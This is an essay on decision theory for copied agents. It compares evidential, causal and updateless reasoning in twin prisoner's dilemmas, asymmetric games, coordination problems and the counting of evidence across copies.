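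Armendt applies the argument to a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Each twin believes their choices are highly correlated but also knows its own beliefs and desires, and this knowledge screens off the other's choice from its own. C is therefore zero, and an evidential reasoner defects. If Eells is right, a copy can lose its reason to cooperate just by becoming sufficiently self-aware, even if it has learned nothing about its twin since Monday.

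Armendt doubts that rationality demands this much self-knowledge. Ahmed goes further in a reply that Neal quotes, where he imagines that Alice and her partner share a "chancy mechanism of deliberation". Alice may know what she believed and wanted at the start, and which way she was leaning halfway through, but she can find out where the process will end only by deciding. Until then, either decision would be evidence of what the same process has produced in her partner.

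Ahmed's reply is strong for copies because they share a way of deliberating. It also explains why perfect twins are an awkward case for Eells. A deterministic copy that knew its own state completely could in principle work out which button it would press, and EDT could then no longer evaluate pressing the other one. A copy that is still unsure of its choice can compare the two acts, and for a perfect copy, being unsure of its own choice means being unsure of its twin's too.

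The copies may also be unsure which decision theory they follow. In Neal's version of the smoking problem, everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs, but the lesion affects whether people reason in a way that leads them to smoke. People can't tell from their desires which group they are in, and they find out when they decide. Eells had ruled this out, arguing that a common cause can't influence a rational person's choice of decision rule. Neal answers that people who think carefully about decision theory have disagreed for decades, so many of them must be using the wrong rule while believing they are rational.

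This gives an undecided copy an odd advantage, because it can learn something from the outcome of its own deliberation, even though its choice is less likely to match its twin's. If the original had settled on a rule that it knew would lead it to cooperate, its copies would very likely make the same choice, but neither would learn much from making it.

Deliberation can also remove the evidence before the copy acts. Huttegger describes this process, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms first analysed, as a loop. Suppose a copy notices that it is leaning towards cooperation. It becomes more confident that its twin is too, recalculates the value of each act, revises its estimate of what it will do, and repeats these steps. Its beliefs gradually come to include the evidence that its choice would have given. If none of that evidence is left by the time it acts, it learns nothing new about its twin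 from its choice, and EDT and CDT agree.

Whether the loop ends this way depends on how the agent deliberates. Skyrms showed that Eells's picture of deliberation doesn't reliably make the two theories agree, even if its assumptions hold. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and finds plausible models in which they do agree. By his account, they still conflict only when an agent can't count on doing what it decides to do.

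The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already described such a case for twin prisoners, and Armendt uses it against Eells. Each prisoner may slip, choosing to defect but ending up cooperating, or the reverse, and their slips are highly correlated. A slip doesn't result from the prisoner's beliefs or desires, so no amount of self-knowledge screens it off.

Copies are more likely than most agents to share faults of this kind. Suppose a copy knows that it and its twin will both decide to defect, but that a fault in their common design has a 1% chance of making both press the wrong button. The two always press the same button, so if the copy finds that it has pressed "cooperate", it can infer that its twin has too. The copy learns nothing about its twin from its own decision, because it already knew what both would decide, but C, calculated for the acts themselves, is 1. An evidential reasoner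 is then in the strange position of hoping that the fault will make it press the wrong button.

Armendt thinks that defecting is the right choice here and that EDT gives the wrong answer. Eells and Elliott Sober had argued that an agent in this situation shouldn't expect rational choice to apply, because something other than its deliberation would make its act fit the correlation. Armendt replies that correlated slips can be far too rare to make an act inevitable. In the example above, the copies press the buttons they decided on 99% of the time, so their deliberation still matters.

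## What changes when the copies' payoffs or roles differ

Two copies can have the same experiences and still face different payoffs or roles. Their thresholds for cooperating then differ, and what each copy can learn about the other from its own choice may differ too.

The size of the payoffs doesn't matter on its own. If one copy's loss and gain were both a thousand times its twin's, the two would have the same threshold.

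In two games, the authorities call the copies A and B and tell each one both copies' terms. In Game 1, A can give up 3 so that B gets 10, and B can give up 3 so that A gets 4. In Game 2, A can give up 8 so that B gets 10, and B can give up 1 so that A gets 2.

| | Game 1: A | Game 1: B | Game 2: A | Game 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +1 | +7 | −6 | +9 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3 | +10 | −8 | +10 |
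| A defects, B cooperates | +4 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.75 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.1 |

Each copy gives up the same amount whatever the other does, so neither has to estimate how the other would behave if their decisions weren't linked. Buhler's appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, includes an informal proof of this for symmetric games of the same kind.

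### Game 1: a value of C that undermines itself

Suppose both copies put C at 0.5. A's expected advantage from cooperating is 4 × 0.5 − 3 = −1, and B's is 10 × 0.5 − 3 = +2. If both are selfish evidential reasoners, A defects and B cooperates.

But B knows A's terms and how A reasons, so it can do A's calculation too. It sees that A will defect whichever button B presses, so the probability that A cooperates is zero given either act. B's C is therefore zero, and B defects too. A can follow this reasoning, so its own C also drops to zero. The assumed value of 0.5 implied that the copies would choose differently, and neither can keep believing it after noticing this. Once they correct it, both defect, so their choices always match.

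Any shared value of C between 0.3 and 0.75 fails in the same way. Below 0.3, both copies defect. Above 0.75, both cooperate. A copy can keep believing in a link that strong if it would take its own defection as a sign that the same reasoning had led both copies to defect. Copies with equal thresholds don't have this problem, because any shared value of C leads them to the same choice.

B may be unsure whether A will do the calculation. Suppose B puts C at zero if A does it and at 0.5 if A doesn't. B's overall C then falls to its threshold of 0.3 once B is 40% confident that A will do the calculation. B has just done the calculation itself, so it has good reason to be more than 40% confident.

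### How prices affect the evidence

The two copies' values of C don't have to be equal. Suppose the original cooperated whenever the cost divided by the gain was below some limit. Both copies inherit the limit but don't know what it is, and they consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

If A cooperates in Game 1, the limit must be above 0.75, so B is certain to cooperate. If A defects, the limit is below 0.75, but there is still a 60% chance that it is above 0.3, in which case B cooperates. A's C is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If B cooperates, there is a 36% chance that A does too, and if B defects, A is certain to defect. B's C is therefore 0.36 − 0 = 0.36.

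The difference is much larger in the earlier example, where cooperating costs one copy $1,000 and the other $400,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other cooperates. Under the same assumptions, C is about 0.6 for the first copy and 0.0025 for the second. The first copy's cooperation rules out very low limits and makes its twin's cooperation fairly likely, so it has reason to cooperate. The second copy already expects its twin to cooperate when doing so costs only $1,000, so it learns almost nothing from its own choice and has reason to defect.

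These figures apply to copies that act from habit. If the copies decide by reasoning and know each other's terms, the first can foresee that the second will defect, and the problem in Game 1 returns.

### When one copy can give more

Copies with unequal payoffs or roles may still be able to cooperate if one of them can adjust how much it gives. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when two correlated agents in unequal positions can find a deal that each has reason to follow. In his main example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each believes the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the deal if they follow it themselves. If the deal requires Bob to send $2.33, both expect to gain about $0.17 by following it.

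Finnveden assumes that an agent's cost and the other's benefit rise and fall in proportion. A deal then exists whenever the product of the two agents' values of C exceeds the product of their thresholds. In Game 1, the thresholds multiply to 0.225, so a shared C of 0.48 is just enough. If B pays 4.8 to give A 6.4, instead of 3 to give 4, each copy has an expected advantage of 0.2 from cooperating at a C of 0.5. Both copies then reach the same verdict, so their decisions no longer undermine the value of 0.5.

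### Game 2: one copy loses from mutual cooperation

A's threshold in Game 2 is 4, but C can never exceed 1. Even if A were certain that B would match its choice, A would get −6 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, so a selfish A refuses. The game isn't a prisoner's dilemma for A, because that requires preferring mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but it still has that structure for B. If B knows A's terms, it can foresee A's refusal, so B's C is zero and it defects too. Mutual cooperation would give the two copies a combined gain of 3, which might matter to the original before copying, but a selfish A ignores B's share.

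The LessWrong post *what should superrational players do in asymmetric games* describes a similar case, in which mutual cooperation gives Alice 2 and Bob 18, while mutual defection gives each of them 4. The author thinks Alice can reasonably defect here, even if she would cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If Bob can transfer some of his payoff to her, any transfer between 2 and 14 makes mutual cooperation better for both than mutual defection, and a transfer of 8 leaves each with 10. In Game 2, B would have to transfer between 6 and 9, and a transfer of 7.5 would leave each copy with 1.5.

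The post recommends choosing among such transfers with a rule devised by Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai. The rule divides a game into two games. In one, the players split the total payoff equally, and in the other, they compete over the difference between their payoffs. Each player receives the sum of what they would get from playing the two games separately. For Game 2, the rule gives each copy 1.5, so it also selects the transfer of 7.5. The rule requires the players to value payoffs in a common currency.

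A promise to pay later wouldn't be enough, because a selfish B would keep the money once A had cooperated. In the discussion, the post's author says that the players would have to commit to the transfer, and sees no reason this would be easier than committing to cooperate. The copies wouldn't need a promise if B's button both paid the 1 and sent the transfer. A would then have to judge whether its cooperation was evidence that B would press this more expensive button.

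One commenter points out that the players can also do better without a transfer if they randomise. In Game 2, if A cooperates with probability 1/6 and B always cooperates, each expects to gain 2/3. But the copies can reach this outcome through their similarity only if A's decision to cooperate with probability 1/6 corresponds to B's decision to always cooperate.

### What counts as the same choice

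The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for the idea that ideal reasoners in the same situation will reach the same answer and should choose with this in mind. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) define this formally in *Superrational types*. All players must have the same acts available, and an act is superrationally justifiable if every player does at least as well when all choose it as when all choose any other act.

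In Game 1, cooperating meets this definition, since both copies prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Game 2, neither act does, because A prefers mutual defection and B prefers mutual cooperation. Tohmé and Viglizzo find the same difficulty in the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Giving both the same probability of choosing boxing doesn't help either, because one does best if they always choose boxing and the other if they never do. (The probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 that the paper presents as best for each player are in fact the worst.)

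The definition also depends on the names of the acts. In another of Tohmé and Viglizzo's examples, the only superrational outcome is for both players to choose *b*, which pays 1 each, but both would get 2 if the first chose *b* and the second chose *a*. They respond by restricting the theory to symmetric games, in which swapping the players changes nothing. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrational reasoning to other games, with a solution that matches Hofstadter's in symmetric ones. The solution doesn't always exist, but when it does, it is unique and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

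### The identifiability problem

Even in symmetric games, the way options are named can affect how well copies coordinate. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online post, compares two games in which an agent and its exact copy each choose heads or tails. In the correlation game, each gets 1 only if they choose the same side. The agent knows that its copy will do whatever it does, so it picks heads for some trivial reason and wins. In the anti-correlation game, each gets 1 only if they choose different sides. The best the agent can do is toss a coin, which wins half the time if the two coins land independently and never if they must land the same way.

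Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the first game into the second, so classical game theory treats them as the same game. A superrational agent, however, always wins one and can't reliably win the other. The post's author thinks the agent reasons correctly in both and that no theory of rationality could remove the difference. The author concludes that people should stop expecting superrationality to produce a neater game theory than the classical one.

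Game theorists use isomorphism to define when two games are the same. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) defines an isomorphism as a pairing of one game's players and acts with the other's that preserves all payoffs. The two penny games are isomorphic by this definition. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) explains that relabelling a symmetric game produces a strategically equivalent game, which may no longer count as symmetric if the definition of symmetry refers to labels. Game 1 is asymmetric under any labelling, because A can never receive B's best payoff of 10.

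A commenter on the post replied that two games aren't equivalent just because their acts can be paired up, since the pairing must also preserve the structure that the players reason from. The author answered that this reply explains nothing, because what counts as equivalent depends on which features one wants to preserve. The commenter could have given the same reply if the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma had depended on sunspots.

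Another commenter, who knew distributed computing, argued that the two games pose different problems. Programmers have long treated getting identical processes to agree and getting them to differ as separate tasks. If two copies can exchange messages and toss independent coins, each can toss *n* times and send the result to the other as a binary number. Unless the numbers match, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance, the copy with the smaller number chooses one side and the other copy chooses the opposite side. The author replied that messages are useless to perfect copies whose coins also match, because each can predict the message it will receive.

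A third commenter suggested letting the players see whether they are player 1 or player 2. They could then follow a rule such as "player 1 chooses heads and player 2 chooses tails". The author agreed that this breaks the symmetry, but pointed out that copies who can see their numbers no longer have to make the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma either.

This reply matters most for copies that have diverged, because the differences that weaken the link between their decisions in the prisoner's dilemma can help them in the anti-correlation game. A copy in a blue hat and a copy in a red hat can win every time if both follow the rule "blue chooses heads, red chooses tails". They still have to choose that rule over its reverse, but choosing the same rule is a correlation game, which similar reasoners are good at.

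The puzzle is less serious than it first appears, because for copies the labels correspond to something physical. If two copies in identical rooms must press the same button, the outcome depends on how each room's buttons are wired. Swapping the labels for one player means rewiring that player's room, so a payoff table that leaves out the wiring omits something the copies need to know. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, raises the related question of what makes two decision problems equivalent, and notes that the answer affects how to compare decision theories on familiar problems such as Newcomb's.

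### Matching reasons instead of buttons

Suppose the left button means "cooperate" in one copy's room and "defect" in the other's, and each copy can read its own labels. Because their choices are linked through their reasons, copies that consider costs and benefits will probably both cooperate or both defect, and so press different buttons.

Finnveden uses this idea to match acts in very unequal situations. He counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, which a twin can also take even if the algorithm then assigns it a different act. His proposed algorithm searches for a joint policy that assigns an act to each agent, leaves every agent expecting to do better than if it simply pursued its own values, and divides the gains fairly. In Game 2, "A cooperates one time in six and B always cooperates" could be such a policy. Each copy's decision to follow the algorithm would then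 be evidence that its twin had made the same decision.

This doesn't guarantee a link. Finnveden notes that agents may only be guessing at each other's beliefs and could use other algorithms that benefit them more. With three agents, two may do best by making a deal that harms the third, who then has no reason to take part.

Different terms also create a problem for FDT, because an FDT agent imagines changing its decision function's output on its own input, and a twin with different terms has a different input. An FDT agent that only compares acts in its own position may therefore treat its twin's act as outside its control and defect. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that most games, including most prisoner's dilemmas, are asymmetric because players usually value the outcomes at least slightly differently. The post's author expects EDT to be more robust, since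 it requires only that the agents and their positions be similar enough and that nothing screens off the choice. The author also suggests that FDT agents could choose one policy for both positions. A commenter thought the argument took the rules for drawing these logical links too seriously, since the links are practical modelling tools that different agents may draw differently.

Armstrong found a similar divide in decisions by agents unsure which of several agents they are. A few principles settle the problems when the agents are identical, but the same approach fails when they differ.

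### Different pay and different values

A copy's payoffs can change because the authorities offer it different terms or because it has come to value the same terms differently. Suppose the authorities offer each copy a prize worth 10 to the original, which the other copy can provide by giving up 3. If A's value for the prize has fallen to 4 since Monday, the result is Game 1. The payoff table is the same as if the authorities had offered A a smaller prize.

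If the authorities offer A a smaller prize and tell B, B can ask what it would do on those terms, and its answer is good evidence of what A will do. But if A's values have changed without B's knowledge, B will believe that both copies still have a threshold of 0.3 and that a C of 0.5 is enough for both to cooperate. B then cooperates and ends up with −3, while A defects and gains 4.

A change in values doesn't always affect the choice. If A's cost and gain are both in money, and A comes to care half as much about money, its threshold stays the same. A change that also alters how A reasons can have a larger effect, because it weakens the link between the copies' decisions.

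Different values don't have to weaken the link between decisions. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that agents' decisions about whether to cooperate can be correlated even when their values differ. Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. It can gain 1 unit of value by its own standards or provide 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Another agent cares about art and lives in a world full of art and suffering, so it too can help others while giving up little. If the two agents think about this choice in similar ways, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will also help.

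Values also determine whose costs count. Finnveden imagines Alice, who wants as many paperclips as possible, and Bob, who wants as many staples as possible. Alice can make six staples for the price of one paperclip, while for Bob the two cost the same. If each has a C of 0.1 with respect to the other, their thresholds of 1 and 1/6 are far too high for a deal.

Now suppose there are a great many agents like Alice and like Bob, and each agent's C is 0.2 with respect to others who share its values. Alice cares about paperclips wherever they are, so nearly all the loss from her switching to staples comes from other paperclip-makers who switch when she does. Since she is only weakly linked to them, this loss is also reduced. The relevant ratio on each side is now 0.1 to 0.2, or 0.5, and the product of the two ratios, 0.25, is greater than 1/6, the product of the thresholds. A deal is therefore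 possible, even though no agent's link to the other group has become stronger. A copy that wants money only for itself gets no such reduction, because it bears the whole loss from its own cooperation.

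## Choosing one policy for both copies as of the moment of copying

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) works out which policy the original, at the moment of copying, would have wanted both copies to follow, and then carries out its own part of that policy. A copy that reasons evidentially instead treats its own choice as evidence about its twin.

### From the input to the policy and back

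Take the copies in the blue and red hats, and suppose that cooperating costs a copy 1 and gives its twin 2. On Friday, the copy in the blue hat decides as follows:

1. It sets aside the fact that its hat is blue.
2. It lists the policies a copy could follow. With two possible inputs and two acts, there are four.
3. It works out what each policy would have been worth to the original on Monday, assuming that one copy would end up in each hat and that the original cared equally about both.
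4. It picks the policy with the highest value.
5. It looks up what that policy prescribes for a blue hat, and does that.

| Policy | Copy in blue | Copy in red | Average per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either hat | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only in a blue hat | −1 | +2 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only in a red hat | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Defect in either hat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copy in the red hat does the same calculation and finds the same policy, so both cooperate and each ends up with 1. Suppose instead the copies are selfish evidential reasoners who have taken their hats into account and put C at 0.3. Each expects 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 from cooperating, so both defect and each ends up with 0.

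The copy still knows its hat colour during the first step, because it needs the colour in the last step to find which part of the policy applies to it. It continues to treat the other parts of the policy as relevant after seeing the colour.

The equal weights in the third step can have two sources. The original may care equally about both successors. Or it may be selfish but consider itself equally likely to become either one, in which case its own prospects are the average of theirs.

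### Why C drops out

Let *c* be what a copy gives up by cooperating and *g* the value of its gift to its twin. Changing one copy's act from defecting to cooperating takes *c* from that copy and adds *g* to the other, whatever the other does. The total therefore changes by *g* − *c*, and the average per copy by half of that. If the original weighs its copies equally, the best policy is for each copy to cooperate whenever

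*g* > *c*.

This rule doesn't include the other copy's act, so it doesn't include C either. Under the evidential threshold, a copy weighs what it loses by cooperating against what it gains if its twin cooperates, and it discounts that gain when the link is weak. Under the updateless rule, it weighs the same loss against what its twin gains from its cooperation, which doesn't depend on how strongly the two decisions are linked. In the survival game, a player who cooperates accepts one percentage point of risk to spare the other player two points, so updateless copies cooperate at any value of C.

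The same comparison determines the choice on every input. A copy cooperates even if it has read the log of the original's earlier games or seen the light showing that its twin has already chosen. Such facts can lower C, but they change the updateless choice only if they change *g* or *c*. Even when a copy knows exactly what its twin did, so that C is zero, cooperating still gives the twin more than the copy loses.

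The rule also applies when the copies' payoffs differ. Every gift in Games 1 and 2 provides more than it costs, even A's in Game 2, which costs 8 and provides 10, so both copies should cooperate in both games.

| Policy | Game 1: average per copy | Game 2: average per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 1.5 |
| Only A cooperates | 3.5 | 1 |
| Only B cooperates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

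Selfish evidential reasoners had trouble with Game 1 because B could foresee that A would refuse. Under the shared policy, A doesn't refuse, so this problem doesn't arise. The change is greater in Game 2, where A loses 6 from mutual cooperation and a selfish A wouldn't accept that at any value of C. Under the shared policy, A cooperates even without receiving a transfer. The original would have agreed to this on Monday, when it was as likely to become B, who gains 9, as to become A.

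*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* covers games like these, in which a player learns its role only after someone has made a deterministic copy of it. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in their paper, updates on its role, so a selfish one in A's position in Game 2 would defect. The author argues that an agent expecting such a game would rather become a UDT agent than an FDT agent, but later added that this may not hold for the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent compares whole policies.

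### One output or a whole mapping

Dai's original version of UDT, now called UDT1, didn't compare whole policies either. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both this version and the one that replaced it. When a UDT1 agent receives an input X, it calculates the expected utility of each possible output Y:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over every history E that the agent thinks the world might follow. U(E) is the value of that history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that it would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" but doesn't specify how it works.

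The later version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs, or policies:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

A UDT1.1 agent can choose its policy before it receives any input. It finds the best mapping from inputs to acts once, then only has to look up its act.

To judge "cooperate in a blue hat", a UDT1 agent needs M to supply the probability that the copy in the red hat cooperates too. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't need this from M, because the policy it is judging already specifies what both copies do. *Conditioning on conditionals* describes a similar difficulty for an evidential agent that wants to be updateless but chooses single acts. The agent has to condition on the fact that it would take a certain act *if* it made a certain observation, without assuming that it has made it, and it isn't obvious what that involves.

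Dai found a case in which UDT1 can fail. Omega, a powerful being that sets up many of the puzzles in this literature, tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same letter.

Suppose copy 1 uses UDT1. It has to decide what its choosing A would imply about copy 2, and there are two possibilities:

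- **Copy 2 would choose A as well.** By symmetry, if copy 1 chose B, copy 2 would choose B. Either letter then seems to be worth $0, and the copies do get nothing if they choose alike.
- **Copy 2 would choose B.** By symmetry, if copy 1 chose B, copy 2 would choose A. Both letters now seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

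Neither assumption brings the copies the $10. A UDT1.1 agent avoids the problem by considering the four mappings:

| Letter for copy 1 | Letter for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best. If both copies settle on the one in the third row, this shared mapping makes their choices differ, since copy 1 looks up its number and chooses A, while copy 2 looks up its own and chooses B.

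The copies must break the tie in the same way. If each tossed its own coin to choose between the two good mappings, they would pick the same one only half the time and earn $5 each on average, no better than if they had tossed coins to choose the letter. Copies that still run the same program can take whichever mapping comes first in their list. But if copy 2 has got into the habit of reading lists from the bottom since Monday, it will choose the mapping in the last row, and both copies will choose A. A spade and a club would make a shared rule harder to find because, unlike the numbers 1 and 2, they have no order that everyone accepts. The original can prevent the problem by settling on a tie-breaking rule before the copying.

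The problem can also arise without ties. Suppose the copies get $20 each when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 each when they do the reverse. One mapping is now best, and a UDT1.1 agent finds it. A UDT1 agent that assumes its twin will choose the same letter still thinks both letters are worthless.

In the same way, the hats help copies make different choices in the anti-correlation game. Dai was more pessimistic about agents with different programs and different goals. Considering how one's choices are linked to others' isn't always enough even when a single agent is coordinating with itself, so he doubted that it would reliably produce a good and fair outcome among such agents. He suggested that they might have to agree explicitly on how to combine their preferences.

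### Two button games

Two games from a discussion of UDT as a Nash equilibrium help show what UDT1.1 adds. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In both games, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the first game, the two players win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing button 1 and both pressing button 2 are the two equilibria without randomising, because a player who switches alone wins nothing. Since both players have the same input, a UDT1 agent that treats them as instances of itself chooses one output for both. It compares $100 with $200 and presses button 2.

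In the second game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. The players win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to obey.

The participant who proposed the games argued that UDT1 could solve the first but not the second. In their strict version of UDT1, an agent tries to prove what payoff would follow if every instance with *its* input took a certain act. A player told to press button 1 can't prove this, because the payoff also depends on a player who may have received a different instruction. A UDT1.1 agent can prove that the policy "obey whichever instruction you receive" yields $500. On this view, UDT1.1 mainly makes more equilibria reachable, rather than helping agents choose between them.

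The other participant did see choosing a policy as choosing among equilibria, and pointed out that an agent reasoning with probabilities would obey in the second game unless it thought this made the other player less likely to obey. That seems right, so the second game is a problem only for the strict version. But the same participant doubted UDT1's success in the first game, because that success depends on assuming that the two players' acts are linked.

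Divergence can remove the basis for that assumption. If Alice and Bob are copies and Alice puts on a blue hat, they no longer have the same input. The strict version of UDT1 then can't guarantee the $200 either, but a UDT1.1 agent still can, by choosing the policy "press button 2 in either hat".

A comment in *CDT EDT UDT* shows how an agent can keep to a worse plan by holding its other choices fixed. A driver on a road with two identical-looking exits can't tell which one they have reached. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who plans to leave at every exit knows that this must be the first. If they consider driving on now but assume they will still leave at the next exit, they expect 0 instead of 1, so they keep to the plan. UDT1 correctly drives past both, because the exits provide the same input and it chooses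 one output for both.

### How much of this the prisoner's dilemma needs

The prisoner's dilemma is more forgiving than Dai's letter problem, because the best act for one copy doesn't depend on the other's. Suppose a UDT1 agent cares equally about both copies, and let C now stand for the link that M assigns to their outputs. If the copy in the blue hat cooperates, it adds *g* − *c* to the total directly. It also makes the copy in the red hat more likely to cooperate by C, which is worth another C × (*g* − *c*) in a symmetric game. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

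(1 + C) × (*g* − *c*).

This is positive for any C above −1. With a cost of 1 and a gift of 2, it is 1.3 when C is 0.3 and 1 when C is zero. A UDT1 agent becomes indifferent only when C is −1, as with copies that might contain either a blue rule or a red rule. A UDT1.1 agent isn't indifferent even then, because it compares the policies directly.

An evidential reasoner that knew its hat colour but still cared equally about both copies would get the same formula. Even a causal decision theory (CDT) reasoner with the same concern would cooperate, since its gift causes its twin to gain more than the reasoner loses. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, then, cooperation comes mainly from weighting both copies equally, as the original would. Choosing a whole policy becomes essential when the copies have to coordinate different acts.

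### Counting the same evidence twice

But caring equally about both copies doesn't make it safe to update. Christiano explains why in *EDT with updating double counts*, using a bet on a mathematical statement that an agent initially considers 50% likely. The agent checks the statement with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the answer is "true". The agent can then take a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. An agent on its own should refuse, because it would expect to lose $9.01 (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000).

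Now suppose that N copies of the agent, spread across a very large universe, face the same problem with their own calculators. The agent cares about their total winnings and reasons evidentially. It treats its choice as settling what every copy with a "true" reading does. If the statement is true, there are 0.99N such copies, and if it is false, there are only 0.01N. Having updated on its reading, the agent is 99% confident that the statement is true, so it expects the copies to gain

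0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N.

It accepts, and would do so at any odds up to 9,801 to 1, as if it were 99.99% confident. But judged from before the calculators gave their answers, the policy of accepting after a "true" reading loses money:

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.50N.

The agent has used the reading twice, first to become more confident in the statement and then to count how many copies would share its reading. Christiano thinks the counting is an unavoidable part of evidential decision theory (EDT) for an agent that cares about all its copies. He would therefore drop the first step and have the agent keep its original 50% confidence when it calculates the value of each act. The counting alone then gives the correct odds of 99 to 1. On this view, updating describes how the calculation comes out and shouldn't be a separate step before it.

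One commenter defended the bet, arguing that the agent's choice really does affect how many copies take it. Another replied that the agent wrongly ignores the copies whose calculators say "false". If it treated its decision as covering both groups, each copy would bet on whatever its own calculator reported. Whether the statement was true or false, 99% of them would win and 1% would lose, so even an agent that had updated would want odds of 99 to 1 and would refuse the bet.

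That reply defends updating only if the agent sees its choice as linked to those of copies with different readings, and divergence puts in doubt how far it can do so. Christiano's solution doesn't need the link to extend to those copies. A commenter in the same discussion asked whether the argument worked only against EDT. The answer was that it counts against updating in every non-causal theory, and that CDT needs to update on what it observes to behave sensibly in ordinary cases.

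Another example from the discussion shows how updating can lead a pair of copies to accept bets that may lose them money and can't gain them any. Suppose there are two independent statements, each 50% likely to be true. One copy tries to prove the first and the other tries to prove the second, and each will succeed if its statement is true. The copies care about their combined winnings, and a bookmaker offers each of them two bets:

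| Outcome | First bet, before the attempt | Second bet, after a successful proof | Net result per copy with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Only this copy's statement true | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |
| This copy's statement false | $0 | no bet | no proof |

The first bet is slightly favourable, so both copies accept it. After a copy proves its own statement, it gives the other statement a 50% chance of being true. It reasons that if both are true, its twin also has a proof and is accepting the same second bet, so together they will gain $1.40. Its expected gain is 0.5 × $1.40 − 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.10, so it accepts. But whenever a copy has a proof, it loses money on the two bets together, and when it has none, it gains nothing.

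Before either attempt, there is a 25% chance that both statements are true and a 50% chance that exactly one is. At those odds, accepting the second bet is worth 0.25 × $1.40 − 0.5 × $1.20 = −$0.25, so a copy that follows the best policy refuses it. The commenter who devised this example notes that, unlike Christiano's example, it requires a copy to see its choice as linked to that of a twin who has proved something else. They consider the argument against updating on proofs somewhat weaker than the one against updating on observations, partly because cases like this one are rarer. Another commenter notes that the statements need not be mathematical, and that two cosmology experiments would work equally well.

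### Whether a copy should keep to the original's policy

A selfish copy in Game 2 may accept all of this and still ask why it should lose 6 on Friday because of what would have been best on Monday. This is a question about dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically consistent if it can rationally choose a plan in advance exactly when it can rationally carry that plan out.

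The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $100 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns these rules at the same time as it learns that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, but paying now just loses $10. UDT agents pay. According to LessWrong, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse, though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

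A's position in Game 2 is similar, but its gift goes to a twin who really exists, whereas the $100 would have gone to the agent itself if the coin had landed differently. A commenter on Christiano's post asks separately whether one would help a recent copy that has had a single different experience and whether one would help a version of oneself that doesn't exist in the ordinary sense. The commenter finds it reasonable to answer yes to both, but thinks a selfish agent might sensibly answer no to both.

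In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, part of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano treats updatelessness as separate from the dispute between CDT and EDT. An agent of either kind can update or not. He thinks the disagreement about updating is largely about how to use the word "right". He says most causal decision theorists would agree that, if they could, they should turn themselves into agents who no longer do what their theory calls right. Such a theorist can hold both that defecting on Friday is rational and that it would have been rational on Monday to prevent it.

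Christiano's post frames the question in terms of what a copy cares about. He imagines an agent split into copies A and B, who will live separate lives and each have a button. If A presses its button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing. Before either knows which copy it is, Christiano says, every version of EDT recommends pressing, because the copies can't yet tell their interests apart. Then each learns its letter. Pressing can't be evidence that B will benefit A in return, because B has no way to do so. Whether A presses now depends only on whether it still cares about B.

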